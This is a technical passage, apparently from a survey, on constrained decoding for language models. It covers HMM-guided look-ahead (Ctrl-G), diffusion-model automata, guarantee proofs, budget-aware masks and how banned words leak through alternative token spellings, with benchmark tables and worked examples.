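| A*esque | 98.8% | 28.2 | 28.6 |
| GeLaTo | 100% | 34.1 | 29.0 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 34.4 | 31.5 |

The percentages are for models trained with keywords, but GeLaTo and Ctrl-G reached 100% with or without that training. The 2023 paper lists 97.9% for A*esque instead of 98.8%. Without keyword training, GeLaTo's text was barely better than A*esque's. Ctrl-G improved on GeLaTo's text with the same language model but a guide eight times as large, which suggests that the guide's size mattered.

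Ctrl-G was also much faster. For five keywords and a model trained without them, A*esque took 614 seconds per sentence and GeLaTo took 143. Ctrl-G took 4.6 seconds with a guide the same size as GeLaTo's and 22 seconds with the larger one. GeLaTo handled the constraint step by step on a CPU, while Ctrl-G turns the automaton into matrices and runs everything on the GPU.

These scores come from beam search, which here keeps the 128 most promising partial texts instead of drawing tokens at random. They show that the method can find good sentences, but not that its random samples follow p(text | α).

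The tests also cover only text that must appear. The 2024 paper mentions excluding bad words as future work, and the code repository *Ctrl-G*, by joshuacnf, lists it as something users can do. Neither reports results for it. Masking alone can enforce a ban, but how much the look-ahead improves the surrounding text remains untested.

### People judging the text

For a test with human raters, Zhang and colleagues combined TULU2-7B with a guide of about two billion parameters. They used 800 story passages and asked each system either to continue the text or to insert new text between two given pieces. In most cases the new text had to contain one to three key phrases, stay within a range of word counts, or both. Each system generated 128 candidates per passage, and the most probable one counted as its output. Three raters scored the quality of each output from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints,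 and their agreement was moderate.

| System | Continuation: quality | Constraint met | Met, and quality above 3 | Insertion: quality | Constraint met | Met, and quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B, instructions only | 3.83 | 23% | 21% | 2.71 | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.38 | 43% | 43% | 2.27 | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

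GPT-4 wrote better continuations but met the constraints only about half the time. Ctrl-G outscored plain TULU2-7B even without constraints, so the look-ahead can't explain that gap. The extra training Ctrl-G's language model had on stories may explain it. Comparing Ctrl-G with itself is a fairer way to judge how much constraints reduce quality. Its continuations scored 4.13 without constraints and 3.96 with both, a modest drop.

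The insertion task relied more on the HMM because TULU2-7B saw only the text before the gap. The text after the gap was part of the constraint, so the HMM alone had to steer the story toward it. The raters still preferred the result to GPT-4's. Both GPT models are now several generations old, so their failure rates don't show how often current models obey such instructions.

Because the guide doesn't depend on the constraint, others have applied the same method to new tasks. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) describes a system that puts only the task in the prompt and lets the look-ahead handle the output format. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G to steer the reasoning that a model samples during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tried something similar on school mathematics. TULU2-7B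 failed to use all the numbers in the question in 293 of 1,319 problems. Forcing it to mention every number raised its accuracy on those problems from 24.9% to 28.3%.

### Look-ahead for nested text

A DFA for nested brackets grows exponentially with the nesting depth. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) instead uses a deterministic pushdown automaton, which has finitely many states and a stack of symbols, of which it can use only the top one. An opening bracket adds a symbol and the matching closing bracket removes it. The text is acceptable if the stack is empty at the end.

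There are far too many possible stacks to give each one its own table entry. But the symbols below the top one have no effect until it is gone, so Scribner and colleagues compute, for each single symbol, the probability that it disappears after exactly u tokens, along with the states the guide and the automaton are in then. For a whole stack, they add up the cases in which the top symbol disappears after u tokens and the rest of the stack empties in the remaining tokens.

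The result is exact for the HMM, and computing it takes time polynomial in the length of the text. Requiring the automaton to be deterministic prevents double counting. Formats and programming languages such as JSON and SQL often have deterministic grammars.

Even large models can benefit from the help. Scribner and colleagues asked four open models, one with 1.6 trillion parameters, to write short, correctly nested strings using two kinds of brackets. All four did worse with less common brackets, such as angle brackets and braces.

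### Models that don't write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of blank positions. At each step it predicts a separate probability distribution for every blank, draws a token for each, keeps the tokens with the highest confidence scores, and blanks out the rest. It repeats this until no blanks remain.

Ordinary masking fails here because a token's validity depends on other tokens that the model draws at the same time. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is allowed in either position, but drawing the two positions independently can produce "..", which is invalid.

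The ban on "x y" has the same problem. Suppose two blanks remain, and the model gives x, y and e probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first blank and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in the second. Neither x in the first blank nor y in the second breaks the ban by itself, but filling the blanks independently produces "x y" 36% of the time.

Dang and Ermon solve this with a backward recursion over the automaton's states. Let pₜ(v) be the model's probability for token v at position t, and let βₜ(s) be the total probability of all the ways to fill the positions after t so that the automaton, starting from state s, ends by accepting. At the last position L, βₗ(s) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. For earlier positions,

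βₜ₋₁(s) = Σ pₜ(v) × βₜ(δ(s, v)), summing over all tokens v

This is Ctrl-G's recursion with one hidden state and a different set of emission probabilities at each position. It needs no guide model because the diffusion model's predictions within a single step are independent of each other, so the sum over all texts can use them directly.

The decoder then draws the tokens in order, giving each candidate token v the weight pₜ(v) × βₜ(δ(s, v)). In the example, β is 0.4 after x, because only x or e can follow, and 1 after y or e. The weights for the first position are 0.24, 0.1 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.375, 0.156 and 0.469. If the first token is x, the second is e with probability 0.75 and x with probability 0.25. All allowed pairs keep their relative probabilities.

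Each complete draft satisfies the constraint, so the tokens the model keeps always leave at least one valid way to fill the remaining blanks. But the conditioning is exact only within a step. Conditioning every step on the constraint isn't the same as conditioning the whole process, which Dang and Ermon describe as intractable. The method may therefore still distort the distribution, like masking.

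The recursion also slows generation, because it runs again at every step. Going through the positions one by one more than doubled the total time per answer, from 24.3 seconds without any constraint to 51.9 seconds. Dang and Ermon instead process many positions in parallel. They first compute how likely the automaton is to get from any state to any other across blocks of 2, 4, 8 and more positions. They then sample the automaton's state at the midpoint of the text, which makes the two halves independent, and split each half in the same way. For 256 positions, this takes 8 rounds of splitting instead of 256 steps in a row. It requires more arithmetic, but the time per answer fell to 25.4 seconds, 4% more than without any constraint.

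They tested the method on two open models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. The table gives Dream-7B's accuracy in percent, first without and then with the constraint. "Most probable tokens" means the model always outputs the token with the highest probability, and "random draws" means it samples tokens.

| Task | Most probable tokens | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON (BFCL-Live) | 63.9 → 71.5 | 22.3 → 69.0 |
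| Function calls in Python (BFCL-Live) | 22.4 → 69.7 | 2.8 → 67.8 |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 36.4 → 92.4 | 4.7 → 91.9 |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | 53.6 → 100 | 35.2 → 100 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 52.7 → 53.0 | 15.5 → 52.1 |
| Word problems (GSM-Symbolic) | 39.9 → 40.2 | 15.0 → 38.0 |

LLaDA-8B was less prone to collapse when sampling, so it gained less there: from 56.6% to 63.3% on function calls in JSON.

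The gains are largest where the model could find the answer but got the format wrong. In the Python task, only 36% of Dream-7B's unconstrained answers had a valid form, even when it picked its most probable tokens. Countdown's perfect score follows from the constraint, since the automaton accepts only correct sums that end in the target number. In Sudoku, the automaton only fixes the layout and stops the model from overwriting the given digits, a common mistake. It doesn't enforce the rules of the puzzle. With database queries and word problems, the constraint made almost no difference unless the model was sampling.

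Part of the improvement comes from changing how tokens are chosen to be kept. A diffusion model normally bases this choice on the confidence of its own predictions. Dang and Ermon recompute this confidence under the constraint, which raised Dream-7B's accuracy on Python function calls from 61.5% to 69.7%.

The database-query experiments used an NFA because a DFA would have been too large. With an NFA, the method favours texts with more accepting paths, so its samples follow the correct distribution only approximately, but they still satisfy the constraint.

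None of these tasks involves a ban, although the algorithm would handle a ban the same way, as an automaton. No automaton for the format can catch the errors that remained. For example, when asked to set an air conditioner to cool mode, the constrained Dream-7B produced a valid function call with the fan on "HIGH", but the reference answer had "MID".

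## What is proved, and under which conditions

Ctrl-G met its constraint in every test case, and a short proof shows why. The proof holds for any automaton and any guide, but it assumes that the decoder always has a token left to draw. In practice, that assumption can fail for several reasons.

### A proof by induction

Let n again be the maximum length. An automaton state is completable at position t if some sequence of n − t further tokens leads from it to an accepting state. The claim is that Ctrl-G's table has a zero for every state that isn't completable, whichever hidden state the guide is in.

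The proof starts at position n, where no tokens remain. A state that isn't completable there isn't accepting, so its entry is zero by definition. Suppose the claim holds for position t + 1, and take a state s that isn't completable at position t. No token can lead from s to a state that is completable at t + 1, because that token and the rest of the completion would complete s. Every token therefore leads to a state whose entries are zero. The entry for s is a sum of products that each contain one of these zeros, so it is zero too.

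The guide's look-ahead probability for a token is an average of table entries. If the token leads to a state with no accepted completion, those entries are all zero, so the token gets weight zero and the decoder never draws it. After n tokens, the only completable states are the accepting ones, so the finished text satisfies the constraint.

The hard guarantee doesn't depend on the guide's transition or emission probabilities. A guide filled with random positive numbers would give the same guarantee, though the text would be worse. Zhang and colleagues made this argument in 2023 for required keywords. Sun and Meel's proof uses only the last step, where the look-ahead is 1 if the token completes an acceptable text and 0 if it doesn't, so errors at earlier steps can't lead to an unacceptable text. The zeros at earlier positions keep the decoder out of dead ends.

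### When no token is left

To see when the decoder has a token to draw, write the guide's look-ahead for the text so far as a sum over next tokens:

p_hmm(α | text so far) = Σ p_hmm(v | text so far) × p_hmm(α | text so far, v)

If the left side is positive, both factors on the right are positive for at least one token v. If the language model also gives v a positive probability, the decoder can draw it. Any token the decoder draws has a positive look-ahead, so the left side is positive again at the next step. A decoder that can start can therefore always finish, as long as the language model gives every token a positive probability. In exact arithmetic it always does, because the softmax function, which turns a neural network's scores into probabilities, produces only positive values.

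The hard guarantee therefore has three conditions:

- The automaton accepts only acceptable texts, and it reads exactly the tokens that the decoder emits.
- At least one acceptable text fits within n tokens.
- At every step, at least one allowed token has a positive probability under both models.

The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the automaton. If a cook types a sentence as far as "peanut" and the school's recipe assistant continues it, an automaton that starts at the assistant's first token will allow "butter", so it has to read the cook's text first. If the assistant writes "peanut \*\*butter\*\*", the asterisks interrupt the match, but a web page will still show the phrase, with "butter" in bold. An automaton that lists only one token sequence for a phrase will also miss other token sequences that spell it.

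Required text must fit within the length limit. If a mandatory warning takes four tokens and the limit is three, every weight is zero from the first token on. A program can check for this before generating any text, because p_hmm(α) is then already zero.

Sampling settings can break the third condition. Many decoders use top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the toast sentence, the model gives "butter" a probability of 0.95 after "peanut". With p = 0.9, top-p sampling keeps only "butter", and the ban then removes it, leaving no token to choose from. Applying the constraint before top-k or top-p sampling prevents this, because the token with the highest remaining weight is always kept.

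Rounding can have the same effect. The compression experiments in *Norm-Q* used a Ctrl-G guide with 4,096 hidden states, in which more than 80% of the transition and emission probabilities were below 0.00001. Setting the smallest 85% of the entries to zero left the success rate on required keywords at 100%. At 86%, the success rate fell to zero and the output was garbled, because some rows of the tables now contained only zeros, and a hidden state whose emission row is all zeros can't emit any token.

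Coarser arithmetic caused a more gradual decline. With 16-bit integers in the main calculations, 99.5% of outputs contained the keywords, compared with 89% at 12 bits and 21% at 8 bits. Rounding a probability down to zero can remove allowed tokens but can't give a forbidden token a positive weight, so these failures presumably occurred when the program kept writing after all the weights had become zero. Adding a tiny positive number to every entry and rescaling each row raised the 8-bit success rate to 99%.

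Even uncompressed guides sometimes failed, succeeding in 97.6% of cases with 8,192 hidden states and 96.5% with 16,384. The 12-bit versions with the tiny additions succeeded in 99.8% and 99.7%, which suggests that zeros were a problem in the uncompressed guides too. If every weight is zero, the decoder should stop or start over, because the proof doesn't cover anything it writes after that.

### Bans with an escape at every step

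If every accepting state of the automaton has at least one token that doesn't lead to the dead state, masking is enough to enforce a plain ban, and look-ahead only improves the text. Decoding starts outside the dead state, and masking can always keep it out. The end-of-text token is usually such a token because it adds no letters.

The whole-word ban on "nut" is an exception. Its automaton allows the assistant to write the letters "nut" because "nutmeg" might follow, but the text breaks the ban if it ends there. If the assistant reaches the token limit right after "nut", the text has to end, so a decoder that masks tokens without accounting for the limit can break this ban.

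Combining a ban with a required format can also leave the decoder with no allowed token. Suppose a field in an order form must contain either "peanut butter" or "jam", and separate programs check the format and the ban. Both allow "peanut". The format then requires "butter", which the ban forbids, so no token is left. Intersecting the two automata avoids this if the mask checks that each token leaves an accepted completion. The combined automaton has no such completion after "peanut", so the mask blocks that word at the start.

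### Finishing within a token budget

Look-ahead becomes necessary for satisfying the constraint when the text must complete something before the tokens run out. Dang and colleagues define ordinary masking as allowing a token if some acceptable text of any length begins with the result. Their alternative, globally constrained decoding, allows a token only if an acceptable text of at most n tokens begins that way. Its table contains only zeros and ones:

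βₙ(s) = 1 if s is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise

βₜ(s) = 1 if at least one token leads from s to a state s′ with βₜ₊₁(s′) = 1, and 0 otherwise

For example, a text that must close all its brackets might have two brackets open and four tokens left. Look-ahead allows another opening bracket, because the three tokens remaining after it are enough to close all three brackets. With only three tokens left, look-ahead blocks it, because two tokens would remain for three closing brackets. Ordinary masking allows the opening bracket in both cases.

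This kind of mask doesn't need a guide. Replacing every positive value in Ctrl-G's look-ahead with 1 gives the same mask, and Zhang and colleagues describe that replacement as removing all probabilistic information. The mask also works directly with an NFA, because several accepting paths for the same text would distort a sum but don't affect whether any completion exists.

Dang and colleagues tested the mask on 1,000 function-calling tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a budget of 128 tokens. The decoder generated 4 or 16 drafts in parallel, dropping weak ones and copying strong ones during generation. The table shows how often the output satisfied the constraint.

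| Mask | JSON, 4 drafts | JSON, 16 drafts | Python-like, 4 drafts | Python-like, 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.26% | 95.40% | 98.12% | 99.20% |
| Budget-aware | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Checking the budget added only 0.03 milliseconds per token to the cost of ordinary masking.

*TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) presents a budget-aware mask for JSON grammars, which allow unlimited nesting and so need a stack. The stack lists what must still come, such as a value and a closing brace. Before generation, the program estimates the smallest number of tokens that each grammar symbol needs. At each step, it blocks any token that would make the estimates for everything on the stack add up to more than the number of tokens left. This sum can be too high because one token sometimes covers several symbols, so the mask may block a token that would have fitted. But every token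 it allows has a completion within the limit.

The test used 100 tasks and limited output to 1.1 times the length of the reference answer. With ordinary grammar tools, two small models, Gemma2-2B and Llama2-7B-Chat, produced valid JSON in only 1% to 36% of cases, mainly because they used up tokens on white space. They produced valid JSON every time with the budget-aware mask.

Valid JSON can still contain wrong answers. When Gemma2-2B always chose its most probable allowed token, 21% of its answers under the budget-aware mask matched the reference exactly. With Outlines, the best of the ordinary tools, 22% matched, although only 36% of the answers were valid JSON. The mask turned broken answers into well-formed wrong ones. This may be worse for some uses, because a program can detect broken JSON and retry. A search that tried many continuations raised the share of exact matches to 58%, but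 took about twenty times as long per token.

### Satisfying the constraint versus matching the distribution

A decoder can satisfy the constraint every time and still sample the acceptable texts with the wrong probabilities. The budget-aware mask distorts these probabilities just as ordinary masking does. In the example of five binary digits, both masks allow either first digit, so 00000 still appears half the time instead of one time in 17.

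Conversely, a decoder whose distribution is within 0.01 of the correct one may still break a ban in up to 1% of its texts. A hard guarantee and a bound on the distance therefore need separate proofs.

### Estimating the look-ahead for an NFA

Sun and Meel prove both kinds of result for NFA-LM, their system for constraints whose DFA would be too large. An NFA may accept one text through several paths, so the system has to avoid counting that text more than once. In their example, "Alice" and "Bob" must occur two positions apart. The text "Alice Bob Bob Alice" meets this with its first and third words and again with its second and fourth, so the NFA has two accepting paths for it. Counting each text exactly once is #P-hard in general, so NFA-LM estimates the total from random samples.

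It works backward from the last position, as Ctrl-G does. For each pair of an automaton state and a hidden state, it stores an estimate of the look-ahead probability and many sets of sampled endings that lead to acceptance. An ending consists of the remaining tokens and the guide's hidden states, and its chance of being in a set is proportional to its probability under the guide. To process a pair at an earlier position, NFA-LM

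1. takes the stored endings of every pair that could come next and adds the connecting token and hidden state at the front,
2. discards some at random so that each ending's chance of being included is again proportional to its probability,
3. removes duplicates that arrived through different automaton states,
4. counts the remaining endings and divides by the sampling rate to estimate their total probability,
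5. discards more at random so that the sets stay small.

For step 3, Sun and Meel put the automaton's states in a fixed order. They count an ending only if it arrives through the first state in that order from which the automaton can accept the remaining tokens. Repeating this choice at every position selects one path per text, which they call its canonical run. For "Alice Bob Bob Alice", the canonical run ignores the first "Alice" and matches the second and fourth words.

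During generation, NFA-LM finds all the states the NFA could be in after each candidate token. It merges the stored endings for those states, removes duplicates in the same way, and averages the resulting estimates over the guide's hidden states.

At the last position, NFA-LM checks whether the automaton accepts the text instead of estimating, so a forbidden token never gets a positive value there. Its hard guarantee therefore holds however poor the samples are, provided that some token has a positive weight at every step. Unlucky samples could still give an allowed token a look-ahead of zero.

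### Three theorems

The first theorem is about the accuracy of the estimates. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. For any given text that is possible under the guide, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate after each of its tokens satisfies

(1 − ε) × p_hmm(α | text so far) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × p_hmm(α | text so far)

The proof first shows that the estimate from one run of the sampling procedure falls outside a slightly tighter range with probability at most 3/16. NFA-LM repeats the procedure independently and takes the median, which can be wrong only if at least half of the runs are. With δ = 0.1, this takes 19 runs. The theorem covers a text fixed in advance and doesn't guarantee that the estimates are accurate for all possible texts at once.

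The second theorem compares NFA-LM's output distribution with the one the same guide would produce if its look-ahead were exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total variation distance between the two is at most nε, again provided that the decoder always has a token to draw.

The factor n comes from adding up the errors from each step. At each step, relative errors of at most ε in the look-ahead values change the next-token distribution by at most ε. In the toast sentence, the guide gave "peanut" a weight of 0.12 and "jam" a weight of 0.4. If the weight for "peanut" is 10% too high and the weight for "jam" is 10% too low, the probability of "peanut" rises from 0.23 to 0.27. That change of about 0.04 is within the limit of 0.1.

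For a text of n tokens, using estimates instead of the exact look-ahead changes the output distribution by at most nε if the average error at each step is at most ε. The proof compares n + 1 decoders, where decoder k uses the exact look-ahead for its first k tokens and estimates after that. Decoder 0 therefore uses only estimates, and decoder n uses only exact values. Neighbouring decoders treat only one token differently, so their output distributions differ by at most the average error at that step. The distance between decoders 0 and n is at most the sum of these n differences. Because the first theorem doesn't cover all texts at once, Sun and Meel bound the average squared error over texts instead and get the same total.

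The third theorem bounds the running time. For an NFA with m states, a guide with h hidden states and a vocabulary of size |V|, it is on the order of

|V| n² m³ h² × log(nmh) × log(1/δ) / ε²

Doubling the number of NFA states multiplies this by about eight.

### How tight the bound is

Sun and Meel ran their experiments with texts of up to 64 tokens and ε = 0.1, so the bound nε is 6.4. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a bound of 6.4 gives no information. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.0016 and, because of the 1/ε² term, roughly 4,000 times as much computation.

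The measured errors are much smaller than the theorem allows. Sun and Meel computed exact look-ahead values by brute force and found that NFA-LM's estimates had a relative error of at most 0.00315. If no step had a larger error than that, the distance over 64 tokens would be at most about 0.20, which is a useful limit. However, the brute-force calculation finished within 256 seconds for only 232 of the 500 test constraints, and those may be the easier ones. The 0.20 limit is therefore extrapolated from measurements and has not been proved.

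The timed runs may not meet the theorem's requirements either. For 64 tokens and ε = 0.1, the algorithm's formula requires about 3.9 million sample sets for every pair of states, in each of more than a hundred blocks, in each of the 19 runs. NFA-LM took 28 seconds on average, which seems far too short for that many samples, so the program presumably used fewer. If so, the measured errors are better evidence of its accuracy than the theorem.

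### Results on 500 constraints

Sun and Meel tested the 500 constraints from the ten families on two small open models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, each with a guide of only 128 hidden states. For comparison, they gave the constraints as written instructions to both models and to GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Luna then graded the fluency and coherence of all outputs that met their constraint, on a scale from 1 to 4.

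| Method | Model | Constraint met | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Instructions only | Qwen3.5-2B | 38.0% | 1.0 s | 1.89 |
| Instructions only | Gemma-4-E2B | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar (masking) | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 2.8 s | 1.75 |
| XGrammar (masking) | Gemma-4-E2B | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | Qwen3.5-2B | 45.2% | 152.6 s | 2.58 |
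| Ctrl-G | Gemma-4-E2B | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 27.7 s | 2.44 |
| NFA-LM | Gemma-4-E2B | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G's failures are runs that never finished, so they don't contradict its hard guarantee.

XGrammar also met every constraint and ran about ten times as fast as NFA-LM. NFA-LM's advantage is better text. In one case, a word had to appear on both sides of "and". With XGrammar, the model wrote a complete sentence about an actress curling her hair, repeated the word "end" dozens of times, then added "and uses" close to the length limit. With NFA-LM, it wrote "for her role and uses the style in the film". The judge gave the XGrammar output 1.5 and the NFA-LM output 3.0.

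Ctrl-G's quality scores are slightly higher than NFA-LM's. Sun and Meel attribute this to Ctrl-G's exact look-ahead, but NFA-LM's error of a third of a percent seems too small to explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that Ctrl-G was scored on easier tasks, because its scores cover only the constraints it could finish, which tended to be the smaller ones.

All of NFA-LM's accuracy results compare it with exact look-ahead from the same guide. Sun and Meel note that they don't bound the gap between the guide and the language model. In the toast sentence, more samples would bring NFA-LM's estimate for "peanut" closer to the guide's 23%, not to the correct 7%.

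## Token sequences that spell the same forbidden text

A decoder writes text by choosing tokens, and several token sequences can spell the same text. If an automaton bans only one of those sequences, the decoder can still write the forbidden text with another, which is called token-level leakage. The hard guarantee still holds in this case because the output satisfies the constraint as written, but the constraint is mistaken because it doesn't ban every sequence that spells the text.

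### Six ways to spell "gold"

Suppose a shop that sells gold-plated rings doesn't want its assistant to write "gold", and the vocabulary includes the tokens g, o, l, d, go, ld, old and gold. The word then has six spellings:

- gold
- g + old
- go + ld
- go + l + d
- g + o + ld
- g + o + l + d

Banning the token "gold" blocks only the first.

A short recursion counts the spellings without listing them. Let N(i) be the number of ways to spell the first i letters, with N(0) = 1. Every spelling ends in some token, so to find N(i), take each possible last token, count the ways to spell the letters before it, and add up these counts. For "gold", N(1) = 1, N(2) = 2 and N(3) = 2. The last token of the full word can be d, ld, old or gold, so N(4) = N(3) + N(2) + N(1) + N(0) = 6. If every run of letters were a token, a word of n letters would have 2ⁿ⁻¹ spellings, because each of the n − 1 gaps between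 letters could be a token boundary or not.

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, count 78 token sequences that spell "Hello, world" in GPT-2's vocabulary. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, put the number in the hundreds. Both groups say the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

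The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, always produces the same spelling of a given text, called the canonical spelling. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, BPE splits a text into bytes and then joins neighbouring pieces according to a list of merges, always in the same order. For example, GPT-2's canonical spelling of "Thing" is T + hing, although Th + ing also spells the word.

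A language model is trained only on canonical spellings, but it gives every token a positive probability, so it can still generate non-canonical ones. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that, for BPE and two other common types of tokenizer, no later token can make a non-canonical sequence canonical again. This may explain why longer outputs are more often non-canonical.

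Each rare spelling normally has a tiny probability. Vieira and colleagues found that, among GPT-2 texts that begin with "Hello, worl", the three canonical tokens for "Hello, world" had 98.2% of the probability, while the same text with "Hello" split into Hell + o had about 0.002%.

### Requiring a word and banning it

Zhang and colleagues make Ctrl-G include the word "snowing" by encoding it as two tokens, 6729 and 278, and building an automaton that accepts only texts containing that pair. This works because any text with the pair contains the word. The automaton also rejects texts that spell "snowing" only with other tokens, but this does little harm because the decoder can always use the usual pair.

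Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states turns the requirement into a ban. The error that was harmless in the requirement is now harmful, because the new automaton accepts every text without that exact pair of tokens, including texts that spell "snowing" with other tokens.

Other tools already define their constraints over letters rather than tokens. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports that Outlines, XGrammar and LLGuidance all allow any token sequence that spells an allowed string. A ban written as a text pattern for such a tool covers every token sequence that spells the banned text. GENRE, a 2021 system for matching phrases to knowledge-base entries, instead stores one fixed token sequence for each allowed name.

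If a banned-word option takes token numbers instead of text, users must list every token sequence that spells the word. A developer can test such an option by feeding it the word one letter at a time. If the option doesn't block the last letter, the model can still produce the word.

### Running every token through the automaton

The repair is to write the ban as an automaton over letters and derive the token transitions from it. For a token v with letters a₁…aₘ, the new transition function is

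δ_token(s, v) = δ(…δ(δ(s, a₁), a₂)…, aₘ)

For every state s and every token, a program starts in s, reads the token's letters one by one and records the state it ends in. For "gold" and the eight tokens above, this gives the following table, where state k means the text ends in the first k letters of the word.

| State | g | o | l | d | go | ld | old | gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
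| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 1 (g) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | dead | dead |
| 2 (go) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | dead | 0 | dead |
| 3 (gol) | 1 | 0 | 0 | dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | dead |

All six spellings end in the dead state. The table blocks the token "old" only after a "g".

Koo, Liu and He make this repair in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) with a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads. Their transducer reads tokens and writes the letters of each one. Connecting its output to the input of a letter automaton gives an automaton that reads tokens directly. They prove that the combined automaton accepts a token sequence exactly when the text it spells matches the original pattern. If the pattern is "any text without 'gold'", the automaton rejects every token sequence that spells text containing "gold", however the word is split into tokens.

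The guide's look-ahead calculation can count the risk from every spelling without any change. The lifted automaton has the same states as before, and Ctrl-G's recursion already sums the probabilities of all tokens that lead from one state to another. In the "gold" example, the number of edges that avoid the dead state rises from 10 to 13, because the automaton can now read both letters of "go" in one step.

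Lifting takes little computation for short bans. An automaton with five states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs 250,000 short runs, which are done only once. Koo and colleagues prepared their test constraints in at most a few milliseconds, while the 2024 version of Outlines took from a few seconds to tens of seconds. The automaton is inefficient to use when a state allows nearly the whole vocabulary as next tokens, and a ban has this problem in every state. Koo and colleagues reduce the problem for free text by computing masks in advance. A program that only masks could also store the few blocked tokens for each state instead of the many allowed ones.

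Xu and Bouyarmane handle long lists of allowed strings without testing every token from every state. They arrange the strings in a tree of shared beginnings and build an Aho–Corasick automaton from the tokens in the vocabulary. One pass over the tree then finds every token that fits at each point. With Qwen3-8B's 151,000 tokens, this took 30 milliseconds for 10 strings and 40 for 10,000. Because the lists contain allowed strings, the timings don't apply directly to bans.

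### Tokens that cross word boundaries

Many tokens include a leading space or punctuation, so "gold" after a space can be a different token from "gold" at the start of a line. Other tokens combine several symbols that a programming language would treat as separate. Koo and colleagues found tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that join quotation marks, brackets and other punctuation in this way.

A whole-word ban on "gold" allows "golden" but blocks "gold" followed by a comma. After "g", the token "old," completes the banned word and ends it in a single step. A program that looks for a match only at the ends of tokens can miss this violation, but an automaton with a dead state catches it because the automaton enters that state partway through the token and stays there.

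Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, handle the same problem for grammars. A parser usually works on units such as names and numbers, and one token may finish one unit, contain another and begin a third. In their example, a B is an "a" followed by one or more "b"s, a C is an "a" followed by one or more "c"s, and the grammar requires Bs and Cs to alternate. If the text so far is "ab", the token "aba" finishes the first B, adds a second and starts another unit. The decoder has to block this token because it puts two Bs in a row. Park and colleagues use a table that lists the possible unit sequences for every token and starting state.

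They also found bugs in existing tools, including some that blocked tokens they should have allowed. An error in that direction can't leak a banned word, but it changes what the model writes. Koo and colleagues illustrate this with two function calls, each with two spellings:

| Text | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|
| foo(123) | one token joins the name and the number | 0.4 |
| foo(123) | every token stays within one unit | 0.2 |
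| bar(456) | every token stays within one unit | 0.3 |
| bar(456) | one token joins the name and the number | 0.1 |

When the probabilities of both spellings are added together, foo(123) is more likely than bar(456), at 0.6 to 0.4. If a tool allows only tokens that stay within one unit, bar(456) becomes more likely, at 0.3 to 0.2. Koo and colleagues report that in 2024 Outlines had this restriction in its grammar mode, but not for simpler patterns.

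### Bytes that are not yet a character

Computers store most text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for each basic Latin letter and two to four bytes for most other characters. Tokens often consist of bytes, and a token may contain only part of a character. For example, the logical symbol ∀ takes three bytes, and a tokenizer may put the first two in one token and the third in another, so that neither token is readable text by itself.

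Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) prove in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that any vocabulary with such tokens can produce invalid text, and that decoding tokens one at a time can give a different result from decoding them together. Most software replaces an incomplete character with the symbol "�", which loses the original bytes. When Firestone and colleagues decoded the opening of the Rigveda in two parts, five tokens and then seven, the character split between the two parts turned into replacement symbols.

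A ban that checks letters can fail in the same way. The "é" in "café" takes two bytes, C3 and A9 in hexadecimal. If the model outputs them as separate tokens and a filter decodes each token by itself, the result is "caf��", which doesn't match the banned word. The user still sees "café" because the display software decodes the whole text together.

Firestone and colleagues recommend using bytes as the automaton's alphabet. The automaton for "café" then has five steps instead of four, and lifting it to tokens works as before. They made this change in SynCode, a tool that constrains a model's output to a grammar, and tested it on 100 tasks in which the model had to answer with one emoji. SynCode had crashed on every task before the change. Afterward it ran all 100 without crashing, and the model picked the right emoji in 62.

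Some tokenizers, including those of Mistral and Gemma 1 to 3, use whole characters where possible but add a token for each byte as a fallback. A basic letter such as "g" then has two tokens, one for the letter and one for its byte, though tokenizing ordinary text never produces the byte token. With byte tokens for all four letters, "gold" has 28 spellings instead of six. A program that lifts an automaton must use the byte that each of these tokens produces, not the token's label in the vocabulary file.

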